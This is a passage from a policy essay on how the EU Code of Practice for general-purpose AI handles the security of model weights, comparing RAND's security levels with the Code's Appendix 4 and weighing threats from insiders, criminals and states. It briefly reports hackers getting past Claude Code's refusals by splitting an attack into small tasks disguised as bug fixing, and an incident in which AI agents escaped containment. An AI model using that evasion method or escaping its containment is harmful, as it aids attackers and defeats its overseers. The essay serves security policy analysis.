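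A single minimum for all companies makes sense because a stolen model is just as dangerous whether it came from a large company or a small one. The chairs also assumed that only a few companies would have systemic-risk models, and the AI Office's information seemed to confirm this. But the case for one minimum depends on that assumption. In the second draft, the chairs wrote that if it proved wrong, they might need "a more detailed tiered system" that concentrated on the most dangerous models. As computing gets cheaper, more companies will cross a fixed threshold of 10^25 operations, and the models just above it will look less exceptional.

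A related objection is that a single minimum can require protection that achieves little. Suppose a company keeps its model private, but anyone can download a better one from a competitor. SL3 would protect the company's investment but hardly reduce the risk to the public, because a criminal who wanted such a model would take the free one. The third draft let companies set priorities among their models but did not exempt any unreleased weights from the SL3 minimum. This seems the strongest objection to a universal rule. An exception for models no more capable than those already public would largely answer it, though the minimum would then no longer apply to everyone.

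Finally, a voluntary code binds only the companies that sign it. EuroISPA (2025), the European association of internet service providers, joined other trade groups in warning that without changes the Code would "deter participation". The law firm Slaughter and May reported that several large providers had said they would not sign the draft that preceded the March version. These complaints were about the Code as a whole, so they do not show that SL3 drove anyone away. Still, every demanding provision gives companies another reason not to sign, and a minimum does little to improve the weakest protection in the market if the least careful company can decline it.

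Supporters have a partial answer, because a company that declines to sign the Code must still satisfy Article 55 by other means, and the AI Office could judge those means against SL3. SL3 would then be close to a general minimum, even though no law names it. The AI Office would have had a firmer basis for this if SL3 had stayed in the Code. In the final version, a company's security measures "will depend on the specified 'Security Goal'" (ALLAI, *GPAI COP Policy Analysis*, 2025), which the company sets itself.

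## The case for letting each provider name its attackers

The final version of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, dated 10 July 2025, omits the SL3 minimum. Each provider now sets its own Security Goal, in which it names the attackers its protection should stop. Supporters argue that a company knows its models and systems better than the people who draft a code, and that a level fixed in 2025 would soon be out of date. The final text still limits what a provider can choose, though less clearly than the drafts did.

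### What the final Code requires

Under Measure 6.1, the Security Goal must cover outsiders who do not work for a state, insiders, and "other expected threat actors". The provider must take into account at least "the current and expected capabilities" of its models. A company that plans a much more capable model for next year therefore cannot base its goal only on its current models.

Measure 6.2 requires "appropriate" security measures to meet the goal, including those in Appendix 4. A provider may introduce them in stages as the model becomes more capable, so an early checkpoint can have lighter protection than the finished model. The duty lasts until the provider publishes the weights or securely deletes them, and it does not apply to models less capable than a model that anyone can download.

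Measure 7.3 covers the Model Report, which the AI Office receives before a model goes on the market. The provider must describe its Security Goal and all its security measures, and explain how the measures meet the goal and how closely they follow international standards or other guidance. The Code gives RAND's 2024 report as an example of such guidance.

The Code's security rules mention RAND's report but keep nothing else of its scale. A provider does not have to reach any particular level, and it could compare itself with an ISO standard alone. But because the Code names the report, the AI Office can easily ask a provider which level it thinks it has reached.

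### How Appendix 4 works

Appendix 4 contains 25 objectives in five groups: general security, storage and handling of the weights, the software through which staff use them, insiders, and assurance. Each objective has at least one measure. For example, the Code pairs "reduction of the risk of social engineering" with a filter for suspicious emails.

The provider must meet the objective but can replace the measure. If its staff handle the weights on a network without email, it might protect the staff from manipulation in some other way. It must then show in the Model Report that the substitute achieves the same objective.

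The third draft of the Code fixed the attackers and offered most of the measures as examples. The final Code lets the provider specify the attackers, within limits, but makes the listed measures the default. A provider that departs from the list may therefore have more paperwork than it would have had under the draft.

The objectives specify little about how strong the protection must be. For most of them, that depends on the attackers in the Security Goal. For example, those attackers determine whether a guard at the door is enough to achieve the "prevention of unauthorised physical access".

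The provider must also "obtain assurance" that its measures meet the goal. The Code lists simulated attacks, rewards for people who find flaws, integrity tests for staff, a secure channel for reporting problems, and software that detects intruders, with a team to respond to its alerts. Several of these apply only "as appropriate to mitigate systemic risks", and the provider needs regular outside reviews only if its internal expertise is inadequate.

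### Appendix 4 compared with SL3

RAND's SL3 benchmark includes everything in the benchmarks for SL1 and SL2. The table compares that combined list with Appendix 4.

| Subject | SL3 benchmark | Appendix 4 | Appendix 4 is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of the weights | A few central locations; staff cannot simply make another copy | A register of all locations; alerts if someone copies weights to an unmanaged device | Weaker |
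| Encryption | 256-bit, with keys in a management system | 256-bit, with keys on a dedicated chip | Similar |
| Machines that hold weights | No sharing with less secure uses | No equivalent | Missing |
| Buildings | Two locked entrances or staffed checkpoints on every route; frequent sweeps, for example hourly for intruders | Access for required staff only; "regular" inspections | Weaker |
| Staff access to weights | Restricted interfaces or an isolated network; limits of 100, 50 and 20 people for different kinds of access | Restricted interfaces for most staff; a limit on exceptions, but no number | Weaker |
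| Changes to sensitive code | Approval by at least two people | Security review, automated checks or both | Weaker |
| Critical software updates | For example, within two days on staff devices and seven on production systems | "Regular" updates | Weaker |
| Suppliers | Security that matches the company's own | No equivalent | Missing |
| Imitation through the model's answers | Detection and blocking; limits on each account | No specific measure | Missing |
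| Background checks | All employees, with screening every six months for those with access | Staff and contractors who have or might get access to the weights | Narrower |
| Monitoring | Manual checks of sensitive activity, automated detection and decoys | Intrusion detection on all networks and devices | Less specific |
| Simulated attacks | Well-funded elite outside team with access to code and employee credentials | Frequent, "as appropriate" | Weaker |
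| Independent layers of security | Two | No equivalent | Missing |
| Confidential computing | Not until SL4 | "As appropriate" | Stronger |
| Integrity tests for staff | Not until SL4 | Periodic | Stronger |
| Theft or sabotage by the model itself | No dedicated measure | Isolation of the model; checks for tampering in training data | Stronger |

The lack of rules on suppliers is probably the most serious gap. An attacker who breaks into a supplier may be able to reach many of its customers. RAND gives the example of Okta, a company that manages log-ins for other businesses. In 2022, the hacker group Lapsus$ broke into Okta through one of Okta's vendors and gained access to 366 companies. An AI company could follow every item in Appendix 4 and still be exposed to an attack like this.

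Appendix 4 requires less outside review than even SL2. The SL2 benchmark requires an accredited outside organisation to review and test the system before the company considers it secure. The Code lets a company skip outside review if it thinks its own experts are good enough, even though such a review might reveal that those experts are overconfident.

Some of the other omissions matter less. RAND includes decoys at SL3 but notes that many experts think they are ineffective. The exact limits on how many people can have access are also debatable, since the experts disagreed about them.

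The measures listed in Appendix 4 roughly amount to SL2, plus a good part of SL3 and a little of SL4. But Measure 6.2 requires whatever measures are appropriate to meet the Security Goal, and those in Appendix 4 are only some of them. If a company's goal is to stop criminal syndicates, and syndicates attack through suppliers, the company has to secure its suppliers even though Appendix 4 doesn't list this.

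### Is SL3 still the minimum?

The two groups of attackers that every Security Goal must include closely resemble the syndicates and insiders in RAND's OC3. One could therefore argue that the Code still requires SL3 without naming it.

The argument is strongest for insiders. SL2 leaves them out of its threat model, so a provider that has to protect against them must do more than SL2 requires. The extent of the extra protection is less certain, because "insider threats" could mean anyone from a careless contractor to a senior engineer paid by a foreign government.

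The wording on outsiders is looser. The second draft specified "highly motivated and well-resourced" non-state actors, while the final Code refers only to "non-state external threats". That phrase covers both a teenager with free hacking tools and a syndicate with a million dollars, so a provider might claim to have satisfied it by planning only for the teenager.

That would be a poor reading of the Code, because Measure 6.1 makes no exception for the more capable members of the group and the recitals call for "purposive interpretation focused on systemic risk assessment and mitigation". A criminal syndicate is much more likely than a teenager to be able to steal a model and cause large-scale harm with it. Under the recitals, appropriate measures will often have to be at least state of the art, unless something less advanced can conclusively rule out systemic risk.

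Even on this reading, the Code does not specify how often the defence has to work. An SL3 system can "likely thwart" its attackers, whereas under Measure 6.1 providers only have to name the attackers their measures are "intended to protect against". The AI Office could reasonably treat something near SL3 as the minimum, but it would have to argue for that interpretation, whereas under the third draft it could have cited the text.

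### When a state counts as an "expected" attacker

Measure 6.1 does not mention states, so a Security Goal includes them only as "other expected threat actors". The measure does not specify how likely an attack must be for the attacker to count as expected, or whether the provider's own opinion is decisive.

The third draft required more protection if a company could "reasonably foresee" a state operation. The final Code uses "reasonably foreseeable" in several other places, but not here. The difference could matter because a provider might accept that a state's attempt to steal its model is foreseeable and still say that it does not expect one.

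Other parts of the Code make that position harder to defend. Providers have to gather information when they analyse risks, for example from past incidents, public intelligence and expert interviews. The Code's list of possible sources of risk includes a model's vulnerability to theft and the "number, capacity, and motivation of malicious actors". A provider that has done this analysis for one of the world's most capable models could hardly conclude that no state would want to steal its weights.

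The clearest case is a company that has already found a state-backed intruder on its network or received a specific government warning. The case is weaker for a model that barely meets the legal threshold and has several better competitors, because a state would probably try to steal one of those instead.

Even if a provider includes states among its attackers, the Code does not specify what sort of state operation the provider has to stop. A Security Goal that refers only to "state actors" would leave open whether the protection has to withstand a routine OC4 operation or a top-priority OC5 one.

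### Arguments for flexibility

The chairs and vice-chairs did not explain the removal of SL3 in their statement on the final text, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces. They wrote only that the chapter had required "difficult trade-offs" and faced "challenging legal constraints". Their reasons for flexibility in general are in the Code's recitals.

One reason is that nobody yet knows the best way to secure these models. The recitals say this "remains an evolving challenge" and that a provider that achieves equal or better results by more efficient means deserves recognition. A rigid list would discourage such improvements. RAND is similarly concerned that an overly prescriptive framework can shift attention from an organisation's specific needs to a predefined set of requirements.

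Companies also differ in how their staff use the weights. RAND's SL3 benchmark offers three methods for letting staff use the weights without copying them: functions that the security team has approved, an environment that limits how much data can leave, and an isolated network. RAND notes that many existing tools for debugging models and studying their inner workings fit none of the three, because they give full access to the weights. A company that does a lot of such research would have to change far more than one that mainly runs a chatbot, and its own engineers are best placed to work out how.

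Technical limits can also become outdated. RAND suggests that a researcher might be allowed to take out one gigabyte of data a month. At that rate, copying a one-terabyte model would take more than 80 years, but copying a 50-gigabyte model would take only about four. RAND warns that such limits may stop working if much smaller models become dangerous.

These are good arguments for letting a company choose its measures, which the third draft already allowed. To justify letting it also choose which attackers to defend against, supporters still need a reason to think that the right choice differs between companies or changes over time.

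When Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, announced that it would sign the Code, it argued that the best policies "can be flexible and adapt alongside the technology". It pointed to its own safety policy, whose most recent update had clarified which attackers one of its security standards covered, based on a better understanding of the threats and of what its models could do. The developer is usually the first to test a new model, so it may also be the first to learn who would find the model useful.

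Attackers' abilities change as well. If AI agents can now do some of the hacking, a million dollars buys a more capable attack than it did in 2024, so a rule tied to RAND's classes could require too little protection. A provider can revise its Security Goal much faster than an EU institution can revise a code.

But flexibility also lets a company reduce its commitments. The update that Anthropic cited excluded "sophisticated insiders" from the standard's scope. Anthropic may have had good reasons, since these are among the hardest attackers to stop, but the example shows that a company can leave out a difficult threat. Measure 6.1 makes this harder in the EU because it requires every goal to include insider threats.

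A fixed level that is regularly updated might offer much of the same flexibility. In their statement, the chairs recommended reviewing the chapter at regular intervals, "such as every 2 years", with faster changes in exceptional cases and continuing guidance from the AI Office. A level that proved wrong could then be corrected fairly soon, although AI can change a lot in two years.

The flexible approach has a clearer advantage if the duty covers many companies. The chairs drafted the chapter for about 5 to 15 providers, but cited estimates that hundreds of models could exceed the 10^25 threshold within a few years. A single minimum would then apply to a very mixed group, while a Security Goal can vary with each model. However, the chairs preferred that the Commission narrow the group.

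### The risk of an easy goal

The main objection is that a provider can set an easy goal and then meet it. It could name only opportunistic hackers and disgruntled junior staff as its attackers, adopt the measures in Appendix 4, and truthfully report that its protection meets its Security Goal, even though the model might still be an easy target for organised crime.

Defenders of the Code can reply that the Security Goal is not the only test. Under Commitment 4, a provider may continue to develop, sell or use a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. Commitment 6 applies the same standard to the risks from theft and unauthorised access. So a provider that leaves syndicates out of its Security Goal still has to explain why the risk that they will steal the model is acceptable.

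The Code also makes it difficult to ignore what a thief could do with the model. Every provider has to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; large-scale cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Its testers need access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. The provider must then compare, in its Model Report, the risks with all protections in place and the risks when testers have drawn out everything the model can do. The second assessment is a fair guide to what a thief would gain.

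If that assessment shows that the model could help a novice make a biological weapon, a goal that covers only opportunistic hackers will look clearly inadequate. The provider must also include a safety margin in case its protections fail. If the risk is not acceptable, the provider must improve its security or take other steps before it proceeds, and it may have to keep the model off the market.

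This reply answers the crudest form of the objection, but a provider can still be too optimistic. It writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, though it must justify them, and its estimates can be purely qualitative, such as "moderate" or "critical". Suppose two companies have equally dangerous models, but one puts the yearly chance of a theft by criminals at one in ten and the other at one in a thousand. The second company can justify much weaker security, and there is no long record of model thefts to check its estimate against.

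Commitment 4 therefore shifts the dispute from which attackers to name to how likely they are to succeed. RAND's levels could help because they link particular security measures to an expert estimate of which attackers those measures would stop. Without a reference like this, the AI Office would have to judge each company's estimate on its own terms.

### What providers have published

Outsiders can see little of how this works in practice. Providers give the AI Office the Model Report, which contains the Security Goal, and an unredacted copy of their safety and security framework, which sets out their general approach. The public gets summaries of both only "as necessary", according to *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025), an unofficial edition by one of the vice-chairs.

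OpenAI published its summary, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, on 28 May 2026 (OpenAI, 2026). It covers both the EU Code and a Californian law on advanced AI. In the security section, OpenAI aims to protect weights and other assets from "unauthorized access, disclosure, or compromise". The section discusses insiders but names no class of outside attacker and no RAND level, so readers cannot tell whether OpenAI plans for syndicates, states or neither.

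The headings in that section closely follow Appendix 4. The measures include encryption, limits on data leaving the system, staff screening and simulated attacks. OpenAI also lists approval by more than one person, which SL3 requires and Appendix 4 does not. The full version for the AI Office may well name attackers, but the public version shows that a company can describe its security at some length without naming them.

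Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published on 17 April 2026, introduced a "Security Level 2+" for misuse risks, according to the newsletter analysis *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. This level adds measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state actors to RAND's SL2. Those are the attackers SL3 should stop, so the company has chosen roughly the attackers in the Code's second draft but describes its protection as an extension of the level below. The name alone does not show how much of SL3 the new level includes.

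Anthropic was fairly specific about attackers even before the final Code. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it described its new security measures as protection against "non-state threat actors". It has since published a Frontier Compliance Framework, which covers weight protection and, according to Anthropic, serves the Californian law "and other regulatory requirements".

The vagueness can also spread through templates. METR's model framework called for at least SL3 when it followed the third draft of the Code. In the later version, which follows the final Code, the overview calls for security measures "designed to protect against threat actors", without specifying which ones (METR, 2025). A company that copied this sentence would still have to specify the threat actors, which are the most important part of its Security Goal.

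Not every large developer signed the Code. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not, citing legal uncertainty and measures that it thought went beyond the AI Act. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the Security Goal. No Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories in August 2025. Meta has published a safety framework, and the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) compares it and the frameworks of four other companies with the Code's security measures. But a company that has not signed has no commitment under the Code to name its attackers, even though Article 55 still requires its protection to be adequate.

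## The case for requiring protection against states

Some security specialists argue that the most capable models need protection against foreign intelligence services as well as criminals, which means SL4 or SL5. If they are right, a provider with such a model could not satisfy Article 55 by protecting it only against criminals and insiders, and even the SL3 minimum in the drafts of the Code was too low.

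The best-known advocate is Sella Nevo, the lead author of RAND's 2024 report. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a US government programme to develop the hardware, software, vetting methods and buildings that SL5 requires. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with security staff from leading AI companies, wrote the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* with a similar aim.

Nevo and the task force want companies to have the option of SL5, but neither says that companies must reach it now. The task force wants a company to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to, and Nevo writes that adoption "could be required, incentivized, or undertaken voluntarily". Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, goes further and says that AI companies "should frankly be required to do a lot more" (quoted in Mehta, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity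 Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*).

The claim that "adequate" already means SL4 or SL5 for some models therefore goes beyond what Nevo and the task force have written, but it rests on their reasons:

1. Leading states want the weights of the best models and have the means to steal them.
2. Nobody can reverse a theft.
3. The thief can use the model for purposes its developer would refuse, or pass it to others who will.
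4. A model that can automate AI research is a much bigger prize than a chatbot, so states will try harder to get it.

Nevo also gives an example of a harm that a company has little commercial reason to prevent. A foreign state might plant a backdoor in a model and wait until wartime to use it, which would not reduce the developer's profits in peacetime.

### Motive and means

Few people doubt that leading states have the means to steal model weights, and RAND's estimates reflect this. There is also good evidence that states want to use these models. According to Just Security, Anthropic concluded with high confidence that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its coding tool, Claude Code, against about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. A few of the intrusions succeeded. To get past the model's refusals, the hackers had to split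 the work into small tasks and disguise it as fixing security flaws. With their own copy of the weights, they would not have needed the disguise. But the campaign also shows how much a state can do without stealing a model, which somewhat weakens its motive to steal one.

American officials have also accused Chinese companies of distillation, which means training a model to imitate answers collected from another model. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) reports a warning from the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA. The agencies accused six China-based companies of targeting Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Later that month, OpenAI blamed parts of another campaign on people associated with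 the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, though CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) notes that OpenAI offered no hard evidence.

Distillation uses a model's answers, obtained through its public interface, to train a new model that may be worse than the original. This is not theft of weights, and even perfect security for the weights would not prevent it. The accused are also companies, not intelligence services. These cases therefore show strong demand for what American models can do, but not that a state has tried to steal one.

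Distillation may still affect the risk of theft. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's summary of a document by the company, describes how stealing the weights becomes more attractive by comparison as developers check their customers more strictly and make distillation harder. A company that secures its public interface better may therefore need to secure its weights better too.

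### The record of incidents

As of December 2025, there was no confirmed public case of anyone stealing a model's weights, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts. They do mention other breaches at leading AI companies, including one of Microsoft's email systems. (Microsoft blamed a Russian state group for an email intrusion that it disclosed in January 2024.)

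Insiders and hackers with no publicly confirmed link to a state have also taken valuable information. In 2023, a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained private information about its technology, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), one of the leaders of the SL5 Task Force, mentions a Google engineer who left with more than 500 documents about chip design.

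Several security lapses became public in 2026. Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability* reports that in late March, researchers found nearly 3,000 unpublished Anthropic files in an unsecured data store. The exposure did not involve a break-in, since anyone could open the files through public web addresses.

In April, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data collection platform and obtained a key to several models, including the unreleased Mythos Preview. The key let them use Mythos Preview, but not copy it, for about two weeks. Anthropic says it contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it and that nobody accessed any weights. Still, the contractors got in through a supplier, a route that Appendix 4 of the Code neglects.

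In an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, AI agents escaped their containment. *Out of Bounds* (Aalok Mehta, 2026) argues that the incident revealed deep flaws in how leading developers handle security. In September, CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) described how three researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, had broken into OpenAI.

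These cases show that people with far fewer resources than a state can find a way into leading AI companies. The same people might still have been unable to reach the weights, which should have much stronger protection than a messaging system or a contractor's account.

The lack of a confirmed weight theft is only weak evidence that the weights are safe. States may not have tried, may have tried and failed, or may have succeeded without anyone noticing or saying so. But a theft that nobody has detected cannot count as evidence of the threat, so a regulator that required SL4 today would have to rely mainly on states' known capabilities rather than on past attacks against AI companies.

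The Hacktron case also raises the possibility that companies will soon need stronger protection even if no state is interested in them. CyberScoop reports Anthropic's view that AI has removed the skill advantage state hackers once had over lone criminals. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes AI-assisted attackers ranging from state services to individuals. But states also have advantages that an AI agent does not give a criminal, such as legal cover, access to a country's telephone network and years to get a spy hired.

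### What a thief could do with a copy

The claim that theft is irreversible is largely correct, but people can easily overstate how far a stolen model would spread. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) notes that Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips to run its Kimi K3 model. Even when such a model's weights are public, most people will use it through a specialised cloud company, which can check its customers and keep logs. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, similarly argues that controls at the right chokepoints can still work after a developer has lost control of its weights.

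This is reassuring about criminals who steal a very large model, but much less so about states, because a leading state has its own data centres and does not need to pass a cloud company's checks.

Some of the thief's advantage is also temporary, because a copy of today's best model may be unremarkable in two years. The danger from a particular ability lasts longer. A model that can help someone attack a power grid can still do so after better models appear, unless the grid's defences have improved.

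*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, warns that a thief could also redistribute an unrestricted version of the model widely. A criminal might do this for money. A state would probably prefer to keep such a valuable copy to itself, although another thief could then steal it from the state.

The case for SL4 therefore depends more on what states would do with a model than on what terrorists would do. Large-scale cyberattacks are the clearest example, because states already carry them out and the Code lists them among the risks that every provider must assess. The risk that a model could help novices make a biological weapon is a weaker reason to defend against states, since a state can hire experts. It is a strong reason to defend against criminals, but SL3 is meant to do that.

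### Models that automate AI research

The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* names "an AI lab approaching fully automated AI R&D" as a primary use case. It argues that such a company would get more value from using its best model for research than from selling access to it, because the model could help build a better one, which could help build the next. A state would then have a strong incentive to steal the model, or to stop a rival from using it. The document cites OpenAI's expectation of automated researchers by 2028 and a similar forecast from Anthropic's chief executive.

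A thief would still need enough chips to run the experiments the model proposes and engineers who can use the results. That rules out most criminals, but not a leading state with a large AI industry. This is probably the strongest reason to treat states differently from other attackers.

A common objection is that Chinese companies already publish strong models, so China may soon have little left to steal. Thiergart replies that sabotage would then become the greater danger. If two countries were close to automating AI research, even a short interruption might decide which of them led from then on. This is a good reason for strong security, but it shifts the argument somewhat from theft to sabotage, which RAND's 2024 levels do not cover.

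The argument also fits EU law less well than it fits American strategy. Nevo and the task force worry partly about the United States losing its lead, but Article 55 concerns large-scale harm in the Union, and an American company losing its advantage is not in itself such a harm. A European regulator would have to show that a theft of model weights could lead to attacks, accidents or other serious effects in Europe.

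The duty may also fail to cover the model that most needs SL5 on this argument, which is one that a company keeps for its own research. The Commission applies its rules to only some internal models, so a company could argue that a pure research model falls outside the duty until it reaches the market, by which time a state may already have stolen it.

### How well companies are protected now

Nobody outside the companies can measure their security precisely, so the public figures are estimates. In May 2025, Thiergart estimated that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, that a few might have started on parts of SL4, and that some were much further behind. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, written after the April 2026 incident, puts the leading companies broadly at SL3.

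The most recent estimate is lower for two of them, OpenAI and Anthropic. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a *Financial Times* story of 4 December 2026 in which two unnamed people placed both companies at or just below SL3. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, said that they "are not even fully at Rand SL-3". Anthropic objected that RAND had carried out the assessments without access to its internal systems. The objection is fair, but it does not show that Anthropic has reached SL4.

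Anthropic's own statements make that unlikely. In its August 2026 risk report, the company said its protections were aimed at criminal groups, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies. It excluded sophisticated insiders and states that use chains of previously unknown software flaws. It added that no leading developer currently meets that standard. Anthropic is well placed to judge its own security and has no obvious reason to understate it, but it can only estimate that of its competitors.

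Bengio and colleagues conclude that AI data centres "may be unable to withstand" the most sophisticated attackers. Nevo goes further, writing that no existing facility can make full use of a leading model and also defend it against a top-priority operation by a highly capable state.

If these estimates are roughly right, requiring SL4 for the most capable models today would put every leading provider in breach. Supporters could take this as proof of how much the rule is needed, and opponents as proof that companies cannot comply with it.

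### Can the law require a company to defeat an intelligence service?

The main objection to requiring companies to protect model weights against states is that they cannot do so. Companies normally rely on their own governments for protection against foreign powers. Bengio and colleagues point out that AI developers lack the classified information about threats that governments have. Even the task force is unsure whether private companies can vet their staff well enough for SL5 without government help. Fining a company after a foreign state steals its model weights could also look like punishing the victim.

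Part of the answer is that SL4 does not require a perfect defence, so a successful theft would not by itself put the company in breach. This answer is weaker for SL5, because the experts doubt whether OC5 operations can be stopped at all.

A more general reply is that the duty could fall on the company's decision to build or keep the model. A company has no control over whether a state attacks it, but if it cannot protect a model of a certain ability, it can postpone training, build a less capable model, or delete the weights. The law would then require something that any company can do, however strong the attacker is.

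There is already some support in risk management for the idea that a company should pause development or deployment if it cannot achieve the controls it needs. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) says that companies should commit to this. Commitment 4 of the Code, with its test of acceptable risk, is similar. Company policies are usually less firm. Most of the 12 that Stelling and colleagues assessed used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like a pause.

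The reply shows that developers could meet the duty, but not that the duty would do more good than harm. A strict version might stop work on all the most capable models at once, and so forgo their benefits, while developers outside the EU's reach carried on. It might not even protect the weights. Article 55 applies to models on the EU market, so a company could probably escape the duty by withdrawing its model from that market and keeping the same weights, no better protected, in a data centre elsewhere.

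## The case against using attacker levels as a legal test

Someone could accept all of RAND's research and still think its levels have no place in law. On this view, an attacker-based level helps a security team decide what to build next, but a regulator cannot use it to decide whether a company has broken the law. RAND did not offer its benchmarks as a compliance regime.

Few critics have made this case against RAND's levels in particular. Some of the objections come from general work on computer security. Others can't be attributed to a named critic, but a lawyer defending a provider would probably raise them.

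### Proving that a company has reached a level

RAND defines SL3 as a system that can "likely thwart" syndicates and insiders, but it does not define "likely". It gives percentages for the chance that one attack method works against an ordinary company, and none for the chance that a finished defence holds. This objection has no named advocate, but the missing number matters. Three defences that stop a given syndicate with probabilities of 80%, 95% and 99% are all "likely" to stop it. If ten criminal groups independently try to steal a model in one year, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 89% with the first defence, 40% with the second and 10% with the third.

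Even if the required security level were agreed, it would still be hard to measure whether a company meets it. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, argues that people can observe that a system is insecure, because someone breaks in, but can never observe that it is secure. A system with no known break-in may be strong or may have avoided one by luck. Herley, a Microsoft researcher, had used a six-character lowercase password at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident. Similarly, an AI company whose weights have never been stolen has not shown that it meets SL3, and a single theft would not prove that it falls short.

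*Guarantees in Security* (2024) accepts that no method is guaranteed to find the truth about a system's security. But it compares security with science and mathematics, where people improve claims by finding counterexamples and responding to them. A red-team exercise, in which hired experts attack a company with its permission, is an organised search for counterexamples.

Herley's argument is also compatible with such tests. A prediction that a break-in will happen is impossible to refute only if it has no time limit, and a break-in can refute a claim that certain measures are sufficient. RAND's attacker classes have a budget and a rough duration, so a test can refute the claim that ten experienced professionals with $1 million and six months will fail to copy the weights.

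Such tests become less realistic higher up the scale. A company can hire a team that resembles an OC3 syndicate, but the testers cannot lawfully blackmail an engineer, so they have to borrow an employee's log-in instead. A leading company could also afford the $10 million that an OC4 operation costs, but its testers would lack a state's power to intercept communications. No one will rehearse an OC5 operation, which would take 1,000 people and a billion dollars.

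Surviving a few tests also proves less than one might expect. If ten attacks in a row fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 26%, at the usual 95% confidence. To show that it is below 5%, a company would need 59 failures in a row, which could cost $59 million at the full OC3 budget. (This assumes that the attacks are independent and equally skilled.)

The methods are also unfinished. *AI Security Priorities* ranks specifications for "adversary-calibrated" red-teaming second among the most cost-effective projects in the field, and protocols for auditing AI companies seventh among the most important. Some of its authors work for Irregular, which sells both services, and the paper discloses that the company could benefit. But their view that these methods still need work is consistent with RAND's remark that judging which real systems meet its requirements is "challenging and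 even controversial".

Defenders of the levels can reply that the law seldom demands this kind of proof. Courts hear experts to decide whether a surgeon or an engineer took reasonable care, and they do not need a percentage. The AI Office could likewise consider a company's design, its test results and the opinions of specialists. This reply is good up to SL3, where experts mostly agree and testers can imitate many of the attacks. It is much weaker at SL5, and a fine for falling short of that level would be hard to defend in court.

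### Attackers who improve while the defence stays the same

RAND classifies attacks by comparing them with what a certain number of skilled people could do with a certain budget. Skilled people used to be scarce, and Sulmeyer (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* that cyberattacks have rarely had broad, lasting effects partly because it is difficult to assemble enough experts. AI agents now supply some of that expertise. Nevo, the 2024 report's lead author, also expects AI to empower attackers with fewer resources, so this concern is not limited to opponents of the levels.

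The change has been fast. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes a trial, run from September 2025 to January 2026, in which 157 people attempted a set of hacking challenges. Access to AI chatbots made no statistically significant difference, and participants almost never solved the harder challenges. Sperisen and colleagues then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, running models publicly available in April 2026. It solved each one in under an hour with little guidance, and the whole set cost less than $20. The challenges had no defenders to notice and respond to an attack, so the results overstate what a novice could do to a well-run company.

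Tests on simulated company networks show a similar trend. *Sovereign by necessity* cites the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which found that in eighteen months the best public models had gone from making almost no progress on a simulated attack to completing more than half of it. An attempt cost about £65. By July 2026, the strongest closed models, with their safeguards switched off, could finish another simulation in six or seven attempts out of ten. The same simulation would take a human expert about twenty hours. Kimi K3, whose weights are public, finished it once in ten attempts. An OC3 attacker's $1 million budget would pay for more than 10,000 attempts at £65 each, though many of them would presumably fail in the same way.

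Criminals are using such tools against real targets as well:

- Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* describes the first attacker Google had identified with a zero-day exploit that it believes AI developed. Google may have foiled the planned mass attack by finding the exploit early.
- The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026) reports on the country's first five confirmed attacks with AI agents. Four succeeded, two of them against critical infrastructure.
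- The Hacker News' *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (2026) describes an intrusion at an internet provider in which the attacker planted hidden access tools on three servers within 13 minutes.

*AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public tracker, lists 177 published reports of AI-assisted attacks in 2026 up to 17 November, compared with 80 in all of 2025. Some of the increase may come from closer attention to AI. But the share in which AI carried out part of the attack itself rose from 13 of 80 to 79 of 177.

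The most relevant case for SL3 is a system that Google calls exploit_agent. According to *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026), exploit_agent compares widely used software before and after each security update, works out which flaw the update fixed, then writes and launches an attack without human help. The hackers using it appear to have targeted French media, entertainment and education websites.

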